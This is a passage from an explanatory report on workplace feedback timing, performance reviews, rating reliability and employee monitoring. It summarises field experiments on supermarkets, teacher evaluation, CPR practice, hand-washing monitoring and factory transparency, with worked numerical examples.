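MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first of these experiments, in which 76 students ordered a perishable product over two 30-day games and could not carry unsold stock from one period to the next. Some ordered and saw their results every day, others every three days or every six. All the students eventually saw the sales for each day, but those who saw them daily made less profit than the others, especially when demand varied a lot. They seemed to give too much weight to the previous day.

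A simple example shows why this costs money. Suppose a café buys sandwiches for $2, sells them for $4 and throws away any left over. Demand each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever it was the day before. The best order is 50 sandwiches every day, which earns $50 a day on average. A manager who doesn't know this and orders the number customers wanted yesterday earns only about $33. If she orders the average of the past six days instead, she earns about $47. Yesterday's figure is accurate and up to date, but the average is a better guide to tomorrow's demand.

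In the students' game, those who got daily figures also placed daily orders, so they had more chances to react as well as more figures to react to. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two. This may not matter to a supervisor, since workers who get daily feedback can usually change what they do every day.

A weekly report that included the past few months' results would have saved Multiasistencia's repairers from searching through old emails, but it might not stop people from concentrating on the latest results. According to Casas-Arce and colleagues, people in Lurie and Swaminathan's experiments did this even though their reports included earlier results. A report could lead with the three-month average and put the latest week further down, though neither study tried this.

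### When workers see the figures themselves

Many organisations now let workers see their own performance figures on a screen, often updated daily, so supervisors no longer decide which figures to pass on or when. In *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, Bernstein and Li (2026) tested this at a gas utility in the southeastern United States.

The utility's mechanics drive from customer to customer, repairing leaks and appliances and turning the gas on or off. Software in their trucks and computers classified their working time each day as productive (travelling to customers or working for them), support (training, vehicle upkeep and similar tasks) or nonproductive (everything else). Only supervisors could see the figures, and they generally discussed them with the mechanics each day.

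Bernstein and Li picked four of the company's eleven work centres at random. Every morning, the 31 mechanics there got an email with a link to the previous day's figures for everyone at their centre. The other 92 mechanics still heard about their figures from a supervisor. Supervisors in both groups kept giving their own feedback in daily conversations.

Over the next nine weeks, nonproductive time fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the other centres. It had been about 31% of the working day, so this was a drop of about 11%. Productive time rose by 2.7 points on the same comparison, but that could easily be chance. The utility had enough work to keep everyone busy, so mechanics could have spent all the time they saved on customer jobs.

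A research assistant who spent a week as an apprentice among the mechanics heard why many did not. They did not want to stand out for a bad number, and one said the aim was to "conform, not excel." Another trusted his supervisor to know that good time mattered more than bad time, but thought colleagues reading the figures would notice only who had the most bad time.

Supervisors turn figures into feedback by adding up results over a period, leaving out what the worker could not control, and explaining what to do next. Workers who see the figures directly have to do more of this themselves. Bernstein and Li cite evidence that a supervisor's involvement can help or hinder. In one study, a written report improved performance only when someone went through it with the recipients. In a field experiment at a magazine publisher, staff who processed subscriptions trusted feedback more, and performed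 better, when it came from a computer than when a supervisor gave them the same information.

The mechanics' results fit both possibilities. In a survey before the experiment, they had rated how supportive their supervisors were. Among those who gave low ratings, direct access cut nonproductive time by 5.3 points and raised productive time by 9.4. Among those who gave high ratings, the changes were 2.3 and 0.8 points, neither distinguishable from zero, probably because mechanics with good supervisors were already getting most of the information in the figures. One mechanic with a less helpful supervisor called their talks about performance "a total waste of time."

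Mechanics who took less interest in the work also improved more. Their nonproductive time fell by 6.7 points and their productive time rose by 8.3, while mechanics who already enjoyed the work changed little. This suggests that the scorecard worked partly by putting pressure on mechanics, as well as by giving them information.

These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because only about half the mechanics answered the survey. Only four centres had the scorecard, so something unusual at one of them could have had a large effect on the main result. The scorecard also showed each mechanic's figures to colleagues, and the experiment did not separate the effect of seeing one's own numbers from the effect of others seeing them. A company that shows workers only their own figures might get a different result.

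### Correct at once or save it up

The experiments suggest giving feedback at once when one case is enough to show what the worker should do differently. When it takes several cases to see whether anything is wrong, it seems better to save them up and go through them together, with the details of each.

The clerk's misreading of "ex works" is the first kind. One order and one quotation are enough to show what she misunderstood. A complaint from the warehouse that she was abrupt on the phone is different, because she may have a habit of being abrupt or the warehouse manager may have had a bad day. The supervisor would do better to note it and see whether other people say the same.

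The rule applies to what the supervisor tells the worker, so it doesn't justify checking the work less often. The repairers' experiment varied the reports people received, not how often anyone inspected their work. The supervisor can still look through the clerk's orders every afternoon and correct any that are wrong. He can explain clear mistakes to her that day and wait until the end of the month to pass on the warehouse's opinion of her.

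How long to collect results before giving feedback depends on how many cases the worker handles and how much they vary. Suppose a plumber dissatisfies 10% of his customers on average, and four customers a week answer the survey. In about two weeks out of three, none of the four will be dissatisfied. In most of the other weeks, exactly one will be, making his rate for the week 25%. If his average rate doubled to 20%, he would still have no dissatisfied customers in the survey in about two weeks out of five. A week's figures are therefore a poor guide to whether he is getting better or worse.

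The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(r(1−r)/n), where r is the true rate of bad results and n is the number of results. For a rate of 10%, the standard error is 15 percentage points with 4 results, 7.5 with 16 and 5 with 36. A rough convention is to take a change seriously when it is at least two standard errors. To notice a rise from 10% to 20%, the supervisor would need about 36 results, or nine weeks of this plumber's surveys, so even a monthly figure is too noisy. The list of jobs may still be useful sooner, because the plumber can remember what happened at each house.

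Under this rule, new workers should get prompt feedback more often than experienced ones. Most of a beginner's mistakes are misunderstandings that a single case can reveal, while an experienced worker's faults are more often habits that appear only over many cases. Employers commonly give a lot of feedback early on and less as people gain experience.

The rule fails if waiting is dangerous. A single report that a mechanic left a gas fitting loose may be mistaken, but the supervisor should still have someone inspect the fitting that day and ask the mechanic about it. The supervisor can wait to see more of the mechanic's work before deciding whether the mechanic is careless.

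Batching also works badly when conditions change quickly. The café manager was right to ignore yesterday's sales only because demand followed the same pattern every day. If a new office block opened across the street, the past six days would be a better guide than the past six months. Casas-Arce and colleagues assumed that customers' tastes stayed the same over the three months of their experiment, and they warn that their result may not hold where workers must have timely information, as stockbrokers must.

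Some jobs produce too few results to review in batches. Multiasistencia's repairers did several jobs a day, so a month gave them plenty of work to learn from, even if few customers answered the survey. An engineer who designs two lift installations a year would take 18 years to produce 36 results. Her supervisor has to learn more from each design by reading the drawings and asking why she made each choice, instead of waiting to see how the finished lifts perform.

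A worker may also forget the case before the feedback arrives. Under a monthly schedule, a job from the first of the month is more than four weeks old when the plumber sees it on the list. The plumber may remember a flooded kitchen, but the clerk will not remember one phone call among hundreds. To avoid this, the supervisor can write a few lines about the case at the time and bring them to the conversation.

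Prompt correction fails when a case looks clear but isn't. Suppose a delivery arrives late and the supervisor tells the clerk to order earlier. If a strike at the port caused the delay, the clerk will start ordering too early and fill the storeroom with parts nobody needs yet. Adjusting sandwich orders to match yesterday's sales is the same mistake. Before correcting a single case, the supervisor should be able to identify the step the clerk got wrong, not just the bad result.

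## Performance reviews: what they improve and how reliably they measure

Performance reviews take a lot of time, but they can be worth it if the worker does better afterwards or the employer gets a rating accurate enough to base decisions on. Researchers have found clear improvements in some workplaces and none in others. They have also found that a rating depends heavily on who gives it.

### Reviews and bonuses in 224 supermarkets

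*Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021) compared reviews with bonuses at a discount supermarket chain in Germany. Each store manager there reports to a district manager, who oversees five to eight stores. The researchers randomly assigned whole districts to one of four groups for three months in 2017.

In the first group, district managers were to meet each store manager every two weeks and ask what the store manager had done to increase profits, what problems had come up, and what the store manager planned to do before the next meeting. In the second group, store managers got a bonus of five cents for every euro of profit above 80% of the planned figure. The third group had both the meetings and the bonus, and the fourth had neither. All four groups got a ranking of products by profit margin and training in how the chain calculated profit.

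| Group | Stores | Monthly profit per store, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 50 | €1,370 higher |
| Bonus only | 51 | €52 lower |
| Reviews and bonus | 63 | €376 lower |
| Neither | 60 | – |

Reviews alone raised profits by about 7%. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. The gain from reviews is uncertain, and a slightly different calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of about €360 to €2,620 a month.

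Manthei and colleagues estimate that each review meeting took at most half an hour and cost less than €40 in the two managers' time. Store managers had 3.5 of the six planned meetings on average, so the meetings cost less than €140 per store over three months, compared with a profit gain of about €4,100.

District managers already visited each store about twice a week, mostly to discuss product displays and staffing. The experiment therefore added little contact between the two managers, but it gave them a fixed set of questions about one goal. The researchers call the meetings performance reviews, but the meetings were closer to check-ins because they were short and regular and nobody got a rating.

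### Why the bonus cancelled the reviews

Manthei and colleagues had expected the bonus to make the reviews less useful, since both give a store manager a reason to care about profit, but they were surprised that the combination did worse than reviews alone. To find out why, they read the notes district managers wrote after each meeting.

Store managers with a bonus reported as many actions and plans as those without one, but far fewer problems. They mentioned 0.27 problems per meeting, compared with 0.75 for managers without a bonus. The notes from 60% of the stores with a bonus recorded no problems in three months, compared with 22% of the stores without one.

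According to the researchers, a bonus changes how a request for help looks. Normally, a store manager who says that the bakery shelves keep running empty seems to care about the store. But if the store manager earns five cents on every extra euro of profit, the district manager may suspect that the request is really about the bonus. Store managers who want a good reputation, and perhaps a promotion that would nearly double their pay, then keep their problems to themselves and miss advice that might have raised both the profit and their bonus.

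When the researchers left out stores whose reviews never mentioned a problem, the estimated gain from combining reviews and a bonus rose to about 5%, no longer distinguishable from the gain from reviews alone. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the managers who talked about problems despite the bonus may have been better managers, or may have got on better with their supervisors.

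The gain from reviews was largest at the start and disappeared once the meetings stopped. Store managers probably paid more attention to profit while they knew someone would soon ask about it. If they had learned lasting skills, profits should have stayed higher. A chain would have to keep holding the meetings to keep the gain, and three months is too short to show whether it would last even then.

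The result also depends on managers holding the meetings. Manthei and colleagues had planned to include a second region, but its senior managers did not support the project. District managers there held only 2.4 meetings per store, and the researchers left the region out of their main analysis.

### Teachers who improved after a year of evaluation

A more intensive review had longer-lasting effects in Cincinnati, Ohio. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, studied mid-career teachers going through the city's evaluation programme for the first time. They describe the programme in *Can Teacher Evaluation Improve Teaching?* (Education Next).

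Evaluators watched each teacher's lessons four times over a school year. An experienced teacher from another school made three of the visits, and the principal or another administrator made the fourth. Teachers knew which week the first visit would come but got no warning of the others. The evaluators had trained by scoring videotaped lessons and used a detailed guide covering dozens of skills, such as managing a class and explaining content. They gave written feedback after each visit and met the teacher at least once to discuss it.

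Taylor and Tyler studied 105 teachers of grades 4 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 14) and compared the test results of each teacher's pupils before, during and after the evaluation year. The year a teacher first went through the programme depended mainly on when the district had hired her, so she could not choose a year when she had an easy class. The researchers also adjusted for her experience and her pupils' earlier scores.

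Pupils scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in maths during the evaluation year than before it, though not reliably so in every version of the statistical analysis. In later years, scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher than before the evaluation, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil up about 4.5 places in a hundred. The teachers whose pupils had made the least progress beforehand improved most. Reading scores did not improve, perhaps because children also learn to read at home and teachers have less influence over the results.

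The supermarket managers' gains ended with the meetings, but the teachers' gains grew after the evaluators left, which suggests that the teachers learned something. They got specific comments on their own lessons from people who had taught successfully, while the store managers mainly had to report on what they had done. The teachers had also worked for 8 to 17 years without a rigorous evaluation, so they may have had more to learn from their first than from a second. Taylor and Tyler warn that evaluating people every year might add less each time.

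The programme cost about $7,500 per teacher evaluated, nearly all of it for evaluators' salaries. Tenured teachers normally went through it once every five years, so the cost averaged about $1,500 per teacher per year. Some pupils also lost good teachers who became evaluators, though each evaluator evaluated 10 to 15 teachers a year.

### Why statewide reforms did not repeat the result

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 US states and Washington, DC introduced tougher teacher evaluation, with strong encouragement from the federal government. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, used the states' different start years to test the reforms. If the reforms worked, pupils' results should have risen in each state after its reform, compared with states that had not yet reformed or never did.

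On average, the reforms did not detectably raise test scores, high school graduation or college enrolment. The estimates are precise enough to rule out gains of more than about 0.015 standard deviations in maths, and even smaller gains in reading and writing. States whose rules included more of the features that experts recommend, such as several lesson observations and feedback to teachers, did no better in maths than states with fewer.

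The national study's upper limit for the gain in maths is about a seventh of the gain in Cincinnati, but the two findings are compatible. If one teacher in ten had received an evaluation as good as Cincinnati's and the rest had received nothing useful, the national gain would have been about 0.011 standard deviations, too small for the study to detect.

Most districts ran a much more limited programme. They assigned lesson observations to school principals instead of hiring expert teachers. Many principals had little useful feedback for teachers of subjects and ages they did not know well. They also had little time for repeated visits, and they put the paperwork first because their districts could easily check whether it was done. Bleiberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the new systems took up to 19 days of administrators' time a year.

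Teacher evaluation is estimated to cost roughly $2 billion a year nationally. With about 3.5 million teachers, that is less than $600 per teacher per year, well under half of what Cincinnati spent per teacher each year, averaged over five years.

The reforms also met opposition that Cincinnati's programme may have avoided. Teachers' unions challenged the new systems in more than a dozen states. According to national surveys, the reforms reduced the share of teachers who felt satisfied and secure in their jobs, and pay did not rise to make up for it. Unhappy teachers may leave or put less effort into the reviews, which could offset whatever other teachers learn from them.

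Bleiberg and colleagues did find gains of 0.09 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in reading and writing in a few states and districts that a policy group had named as models. But the group chose these places partly because their results had improved, so the gains don't show that evaluation caused the improvement. According to The Hechinger Report, an earlier version of the study found that pupils did much better in about six states and worse in about six others. With more than forty states, scores would rise in some and fall in others even if evaluation had no effect.

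Bleiberg and colleagues describe an experiment in Chicago in which reading results improved in the first group of schools to adopt a new evaluation system, but not in the group that adopted it a year later. This suggests that the same system can work one year and fail the next. An organisation that copies a successful review programme therefore needs to match its evaluators' skill and time as well as copy its forms.

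### When workers review their managers

Workers can also review their managers. Cai and Wang (2020), in *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, ran an experiment at a Chinese car maker with 76 production teams and about 1,250 workers. In half the teams, chosen at random, workers rated their manager every month for eight months, scoring organisation, adaptability, fairness, openness to suggestions and empathy from 1 to 5. The ratings were anonymous, and collecting them took less than ten minutes per team each month. The firm posted each manager's average score on the team's notice board.

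For the first six months, these ratings made up 20% of the manager's monthly performance score, which affected bonuses, raises and promotion. In the last two months, workers kept giving ratings, but these no longer counted toward the score. In the other teams, the firm kept judging managers only by results such as meeting production targets.

Workers who rated their managers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to leave the firm over about a year, which cut departures roughly in half. Their teams' overall performance scores were about two points higher than those of the comparison teams, which averaged 97 out of 100. The teams did better because they lost fewer people and so had fewer beginners to train. The workers who stayed did not become more productive.

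Workers reported that managers encouraged them more, criticised them less and showed more empathy. The better production results continued after the ratings stopped counting towards pay, and even after workers stopped rating their managers. People who joined the teams later, and had never rated anyone, also described their managers as more encouraging than new workers in the other teams did. This result is less certain because there were only 69 of these newcomers.

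Cai and Wang tested whether the results came from workers simply liking having a say. Among the teams that gave ratings, performance was higher where the manager still remembered the ratings some months later, but it did not depend on whether the workers remembered them. This suggests that the managers changed, although managers who remember feedback may be more conscientious anyway. In the published version of the study, Cai and Wang attribute the results to managers learning from the ratings. The firm later extended the system to nearly 20,000 workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why workers should evaluate their managers*.

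Money was at stake here too, but it did not stop people from reporting problems as it had in the supermarkets, probably because the people who knew about the problems did not stand to gain the bonus. Workers could anonymously give their manager a low score for fairness. In the supermarkets, a store manager with a bonus had to describe his own difficulties, in person, to the supervisor who would judge him.

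### How much of a rating is about the worker

All these programmes can help people improve without measuring anyone accurately. But a firm that uses ratings to decide whom to promote or dismiss needs to know how much a rating reflects the worker and how much it reflects the rater.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, used ratings of nearly 4,500 managers to separate the effect of a manager's performance from the effect of who was rating. Two bosses, two colleagues and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. When several raters agreed that a manager was good, the researchers could attribute the agreement to the manager's performance. If only one rater gave a manager high marks for everything, the difference had more to do with that rater.

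In two sets of performance ratings of managers, raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% and 53% of the variation in ratings. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

Some of the raters' share comes from honest raters having watched different work, rather than from prejudice or carelessness. A colleague who works with a manager every day sees things that a boss in another building does not. The ratings in the study were meant to help the managers develop, not to set their pay. Raters might be more careful when pay is at stake, or more generous to avoid an argument.

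More raters would help. Suppose a quarter of the variation in a single rating reflects the worker and the rest differs independently from one rater to another. If s is the share that reflects the worker and n is the number of raters, the share in their average rating is:

s / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.25, the figure is 25% for one rater, 50% for three and 70% for seven. It would be 84% for the car maker's teams, which had about 16 workers each. The true figure is probably lower because teammates talk to each other and may share a grudge.

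Asking the same supervisor to rate more often helps much less, because it averages out his good and bad days but not his preferences, such as valuing speed above everything else.

Ratings are more informative in some jobs than in others. *How do managers evaluate individual contributions to team production* (2022) compared yearly ratings with a measure of how a team's output changed when a particular employee was on it. The ratings tracked this measure fairly well for employees who had enough authority to direct the work and who moved often between teams. This makes sense because a supervisor who has seen someone in only one team cannot easily tell whether the person or the team deserves the credit.

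In Cincinnati, pupils did 0.09 standard deviations better in maths and 0.08 better in reading when their teacher's evaluation score was one standard deviation higher. The scores therefore contained real information about teaching, but they came from several visits by trained observers, and few supervisors can evaluate workers that thoroughly.

The final ratings still put more than 90% of the teachers in the top two of four levels. Under the statewide reforms, evaluators rated fewer than 1% of teachers nationally as unsatisfactory. When nearly everyone gets a good rating, an employer can't use the ratings to choose between people. Taylor and Tyler found that the marks for individual skills and single lessons were much less generous, and they think those marks did more than the final score to help teachers improve.

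### Whether to stop rating people

In *Performance evaluation will not die, but it should* (2020), Kevin Murphy, a psychologist who has studied appraisal for decades, argues for abandoning it. He says that researchers have repeatedly failed to find a reliable way to judge performance, that feedback from appraisals is of limited value, and that organisations make little use of the results. On this view, supervisors would still set goals and talk to people about their work, but would not produce a yearly score.

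Defenders of ratings had answered much of this four years earlier in *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (2016), a published debate in which Murphy also took part. They argued that organisations judge their workers whether or not they use a rating form, and that if judging them is difficult, psychologists should work on improving it instead of giving up.

The disagreement matters most when an employer has to choose between people. A firm with five candidates for one promotion will rely on somebody's opinion. If it abolishes ratings, that opinion will probably come from the same supervisor, with the same preferences, but candidates will have no written record to challenge. At the German supermarket chain, district managers' yearly evaluations strongly predicted store managers' later pay. If the chain had abolished the evaluations, it would still have had to decide what to pay store managers.

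Murphy's case is much stronger where nobody uses the rating. If every clerk in the purchasing department gets "meets expectations" and the same raise, the firm could drop the rating and lose nothing. An employer can check whether its ratings matter by asking which decisions would have been different without last year's ratings.

### Deloitte's two million hours

Performance reviews can take a lot of time. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, found that it was spending about 2 million hours a year on filling in forms, holding meetings and agreeing ratings, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Changing performance reviews*. AESC, an association of executive search firms, reports that the system covered 65,000 people. That is about 31 hours per employee per year, or nearly four working days, including the time of everyone involved in judging that employee.

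Deloitte began redesigning its performance reviews in 2013 and announced in 2015 that it was scrapping the annual review. Team leaders began talking with their staff more frequently, and the company collected information about performance more often. Other large companies made similar changes. The software company Adobe gave up its annual review in 2012 and now holds three structured conversations a year, according to The Irish Times' *Why staff performance reviews need a makeover* (2026). The first sets expectations, the second covers progress and the third reviews results.

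Frequent check-ins do not necessarily save time. A half-hour check-in between two people takes an hour of work. Check-ins every two weeks would therefore take 26 hours per employee per year, only slightly less than Deloitte's old system, and weekly check-ins would take 52. Switching might still be worthwhile if people spend those hours discussing current work instead of negotiating a score for last year's.

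The published evidence from Deloitte is mostly testimony. In TLNT's *Here's what happened when Deloitte dumped the annual review*, a company representative recalls employees calling the new system "easier and better", and a senior tax manager says frequent check-ins help her deal with problems sooner. Deloitte's *Performance management* (2017) states that check-ins and continuous feedback are "definitely working". The firm advises other companies on managing staff, so it is not a neutral source.

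Later surveys are less encouraging. In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 61% of managers and 72% of workers could not say they trusted their organisation's way of managing performance. The Irish Times cites a Gallup poll in which only 2% of heads of human resources said their system worked, and 14% of employees strongly agreed that theirs inspired them to improve. These figures show that ten years of well-publicised redesigns have not fixed performance management for most organisations, but they cover companies with every kind of system, so they do not show that check-ins fail.

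The best evidence for check-ins comes from the German supermarkets, where a short conversation every two weeks about one clear goal raised profits at very little cost. But the chain kept its annual evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company drops it. Nor does it show that fortnightly meetings are better than monthly ones, and the Spanish repairers did best with monthly reports. A company with many similar branches could test the effect of dropping the annual rating by holding check-ins in all of them and removing the rating in half, chosen at random. After a year or two, it could compare the branches' results, how many people had left, and how well the people it promoted were doing.

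## What workers do when checks stop, and when they are too close

At the German supermarkets, the extra profit disappeared once the fortnightly meetings stopped. When checks stop, practice can help a worker who forgets how to do part of the job, but it does little for one who remembers how and stops bothering. When checks are very close, people who feel watched may hide what they do, or do no more than the rules demand.

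### Practising resuscitation

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) involves pushing hard and fast on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. A nurse can go months without having to do it, and so can lose the skill while doing the rest of the job well. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested how often hospital staff need to practise CPR.

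The researchers randomly assigned people to practise CPR on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. In each session they did CPR for two minutes, with visual feedback and a coach's advice, and had up to three attempts to reach an "excellent" standard. To meet it, at least 90% of their compressions had to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, come at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and let the chest rise fully in between. Only 5% of the 167 participants, all nurses at one Ontario hospital, met the standard at the start (Northern Ontario School of Medicine, 2019).

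| Practice sessions | Nurses doing excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice did better than each of the other three schedules by more than chance would explain. Those three are hard to tell apart because, with about 42 nurses in each group, the gap between 26% and 15% is only about 1.3 standard errors.

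Very few nurses could do excellent CPR at the start, so monthly practice must have built the skill as well as preserved it. The monthly group also practised far more in total, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of more sessions from that of shorter gaps.

*Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance* has clearer evidence of forgetting. Students who practised for six minutes a month kept or improved their skills over a year. Between months nine and twelve, the comparison group became significantly worse at pressing the chest deeply enough.

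Practising less often may be enough to meet a less demanding standard. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between medical students who practised every three months and those who practised every six. The two groups' overall scores averaged about 96% and 95% respectively, up from 86% at the start. These scores averaged several parts of the technique, whereas Anderson and colleagues counted only people who got everything right at once. Someone who presses a little too lightly could have a high average score and still fail the stricter test.

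A rough formula shows how much the standard matters. The meta-analysis of physical skills described earlier estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without use. Call this half-life h, and assume that people go on losing the same proportion each month. The longest gap that keeps a share m of the gain is then:

T = h × log₂(1/m)

To keep 90% of the gain, people need to practice about once a month. To keep 80%, they need to practice about every two months, and to keep half, every six and a half months. That half-life is an average over many different skills, and people may forget more slowly after each session. A supervisor should therefore treat these intervals as a starting point and test people just before a session to see how much they have kept.

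Six minutes a month is only 72 minutes a year for each nurse, but someone also has to provide the manikin and cover the ward. Anderson and colleagues thought researchers should study whether monthly training is worth its cost. A review of retraining in children's CPR, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found no agreement on the best interval. As little as two minutes a month could help, but many people dropped out of programmes with frequent sessions. Better scores on a manikin also do not prove that more patients survive.

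People don't need such a timetable for skills they use every day, but the purchasing clerk fills in the customs form only once a year, so her supervisor should go through it with her beforehand.

### Hand washing with and without monitoring

Hospital staff follow hand-washing rules less than half the time on average, Staats, Dai and colleagues noted when they presented their 2017 paper, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. Forgetting cannot explain why staff skip hand-washing so often. The researchers studied hospitals that began to record electronically whether each caregiver washed their hands. The records covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

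Individual monitoring greatly improved hand washing, but part of the gain wore off. According to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018), after three years caregivers were using the dispensers only as much as they had in the first month of monitoring, though still more than before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to cancel the whole improvement.

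Some units stopped monitoring individuals but left the counters on the dispensers running. Staats and colleagues were surprised to find that hand washing then fell below its level before the monitoring began. A hospital that monitors its staff for a few months and then stops could therefore end up worse off than if it had never started.

Monitoring may have weakened people's own reasons for washing their hands. A nurse who used to do it to protect patients may come to think of it as something the hospital counts, and see less point in it when the counting stops. The staff may also have concluded that their managers no longer cared. Or the units that gave up monitoring may have had other troubles, such as a change of manager, that would have reduced hand washing anyway. It is unclear from the records which explanation is right.

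At the Chinese car maker, by contrast, managers kept treating their teams better after the workers' ratings stopped, probably because they had learned something from the ratings. The caregivers already knew how and when to wash their hands, so they had little to learn from monitoring. It worked mainly by holding them to account, and that effect lasts only as long as the monitoring continues. Staats and colleagues warn that managers cannot "monitor and forget". According to UCLA Anderson Review, they advise combining the technology with good leadership and shared norms.

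### Who cheats when audits are rare

A supervisor who can't check everything might check a small sample. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested what happens when the sample shrinks, at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Callers earned more if they brought in more pledges, which gave them a reason to record pledges that nobody had made. The company caught some of these false pledges by calling the supposed donors back, and the researchers varied the audit rate that callers experienced.

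Economists often assume that workers in this position cheat whenever the gain is greater than the chance of an audit times the loss from getting caught. If a false pledge earns a caller $2 and getting caught costs $40 in lost pay, cheating pays when the company audits fewer than 5% of pledges. Under this assumption, the caller would stay honest if the company cut audits from 30% to 10% of pledges, but would start cheating if it then cut them to 3%.

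Many callers did cheat more when audits became rarer, but a substantial share did not respond to the change at all. Those who cheated more tended to be the ones who thought the company treated them badly in general.

Someone inclined to cheat may also be quicker to complain about the company, so this doesn't prove that kinder treatment would make people honest. But it does suggest that the harm from checking less depends on who works there. If most of the clerks at the lift-repair firm would get three quotations for a large order without any checks, the checks exist to deter the few who wouldn't. The supervisor can't tell in advance who those few are, so everyone's orders have to stay in the sample.

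### Doubting whether the manager pays attention

A caller learns something about the audit rate whenever the company catches a colleague. In many jobs, workers have no such evidence and must guess whether the manager is following their work at all. *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance* (Halac and Prat, 2016) models mathematically how this guessing affects effort.

In their model, a manager is either paying attention or not, where paying attention means understanding the work well enough to recognise a good idea. Her attention lapses at random, for instance because another department needs her time, and restoring it costs her something. The worker cannot see when it lapses. She recognises good work only while she is paying attention, and her chance of doing so at any moment is then proportional to the worker's effort.

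The worker values recognition, either for its own sake or because a bonus comes with it. Let b be its value to him, μ (mu) the rate at which an attentive manager recognises his work when he makes full effort, and x his estimate of the chance that she is attentive. Effort of a brings him an expected benefit of μxab and costs him a²/2, so his best choice is:

a = μbx

The worker's effort is therefore proportional to x. Each time the manager recognises his work, x returns to 1, because she can only do so if she is paying attention. Silence then lowers x, both because her attention may have lapsed since and because she would probably have said something by now if it had not.

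Suppose an engineer who designs lift installations thinks his manager has a 10% chance each month of ceasing to pay attention, and that an attentive manager would praise his work in one month out of five. After six months of silence, the chance of a lapse alone would lower x to 53%. Including the missing praise lowers it to 36%, and his effort falls to about a third of what it was. In the full model, the drop is somewhat slower, because a worker who is trying less also expects less praise.

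The manager could prevent this by restoring her attention every time it lapsed. But if workers were sure she would, they would work hard whether or not she did, so she could skip it. Halac and Prat show that she does nothing for a while after recognising good work, and then restores her attention only some of the time, which is too little to stop effort from falling. As effort falls, there is less good work to recognise, so restoring her attention is less likely to be worthwhile, and eventually she does it less often. Even if she does restore it, it may be a long time before the worker does something that lets her show it.

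Effort keeps declining only when the manager mainly recognises good work. If she mainly catches faults, a worker who slackens gives her more to catch, so she has a reason to keep checking. After each fault she catches, the worker's effort falls for a time and then levels off. Halac and Prat suggest that managers typically recognise good work in jobs that depend on new ideas, and catch faults in maintenance and quality control. By this reasoning, a long silence from the manager does more harm to an engineer who designs lifts than to a mechanic who services them.

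If the worker could see whether the manager was paying attention, the manager would start paying attention again after every lapse, as long as the worker's extra effort was worth it to her. She can come close to making her attention visible by asking the engineer why he moved the motor room, a question that only someone who had studied the drawings would ask. Telling him that he is doing great work would not help, because a manager who had read nothing could say the same.

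Halac and Prat did not test their model on real workplaces. The model also assumes that the manager cannot commit to a schedule of checks, whereas inspectors in the theory of random inspection can. If she goes through the engineer's drawings with him on the first Monday of every month, he has less need to guess whether she is paying attention to his work.

### Hiding better methods

Workers who know they are being watched can also do worse. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, people looking up hardware prices got faster while the experimenter stood there. But Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found the opposite at a mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see clearly across floors as long as several football fields.

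Three students who had grown up in China worked on the production lines for a month as ordinary operators. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The other operators soon taught them faster and easier ways to do their jobs, and told them not to use these when managers or customers were nearby.

One job was to put barcode stickers on small metal covers and scan them into the computer. In the official method, operators peeled off a label, fitted it and a cover to a circuit board, and later took each board back out of its rack to scan it. The operators preferred to scan the labels while they were still lined up on the roll. One of the students thought sticking them on this way was at least four times as fast. When a quality inspector was hovering, the operators went back to the official method if they had time. Bernstein observed that lines produced less while managers were supervising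 them.

The operators earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster earned them nothing extra. They said they used their own methods to meet production targets, and hid these methods because persuading managers would take too long. A training coordinator who had started on the lines said that workers often found better methods but lacked the data to prove it. The suggestion boxes stayed empty. The open floor made hiding easier, since operators could see the managers' coloured hats from far away.

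Some of what the workers hid could have done harm. Colleagues offered to teach one student to check two phones at once, which she thought was against the rules. On one line, the person keeping the progress board appeared to write 240 every hour without looking at the real count. Some lines used more people than the plan allowed and sent the extra workers to a rest area when an important visitor came. Anyone who used those staffing figures to plan the next product would have given it too few workers.

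Bernstein then ran a five-month experiment in which curtains screened some of the lines from view. Even this modest privacy significantly improved those lines' performance, and the improvement lasted. He suggests that the privacy let the operators try new methods and work with fewer distractions.

The curtains gave each group privacy, but operators within a group could still watch and help each other, and the factory could still count and test the phones they made. The experiment therefore supports letting people work unwatched when a supervisor can quickly judge the results. It gives much weaker support for leaving a gas mechanic unwatched, since a badly tightened fitting may not leak until long after the job is finished.

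### When a rule looks like distrust

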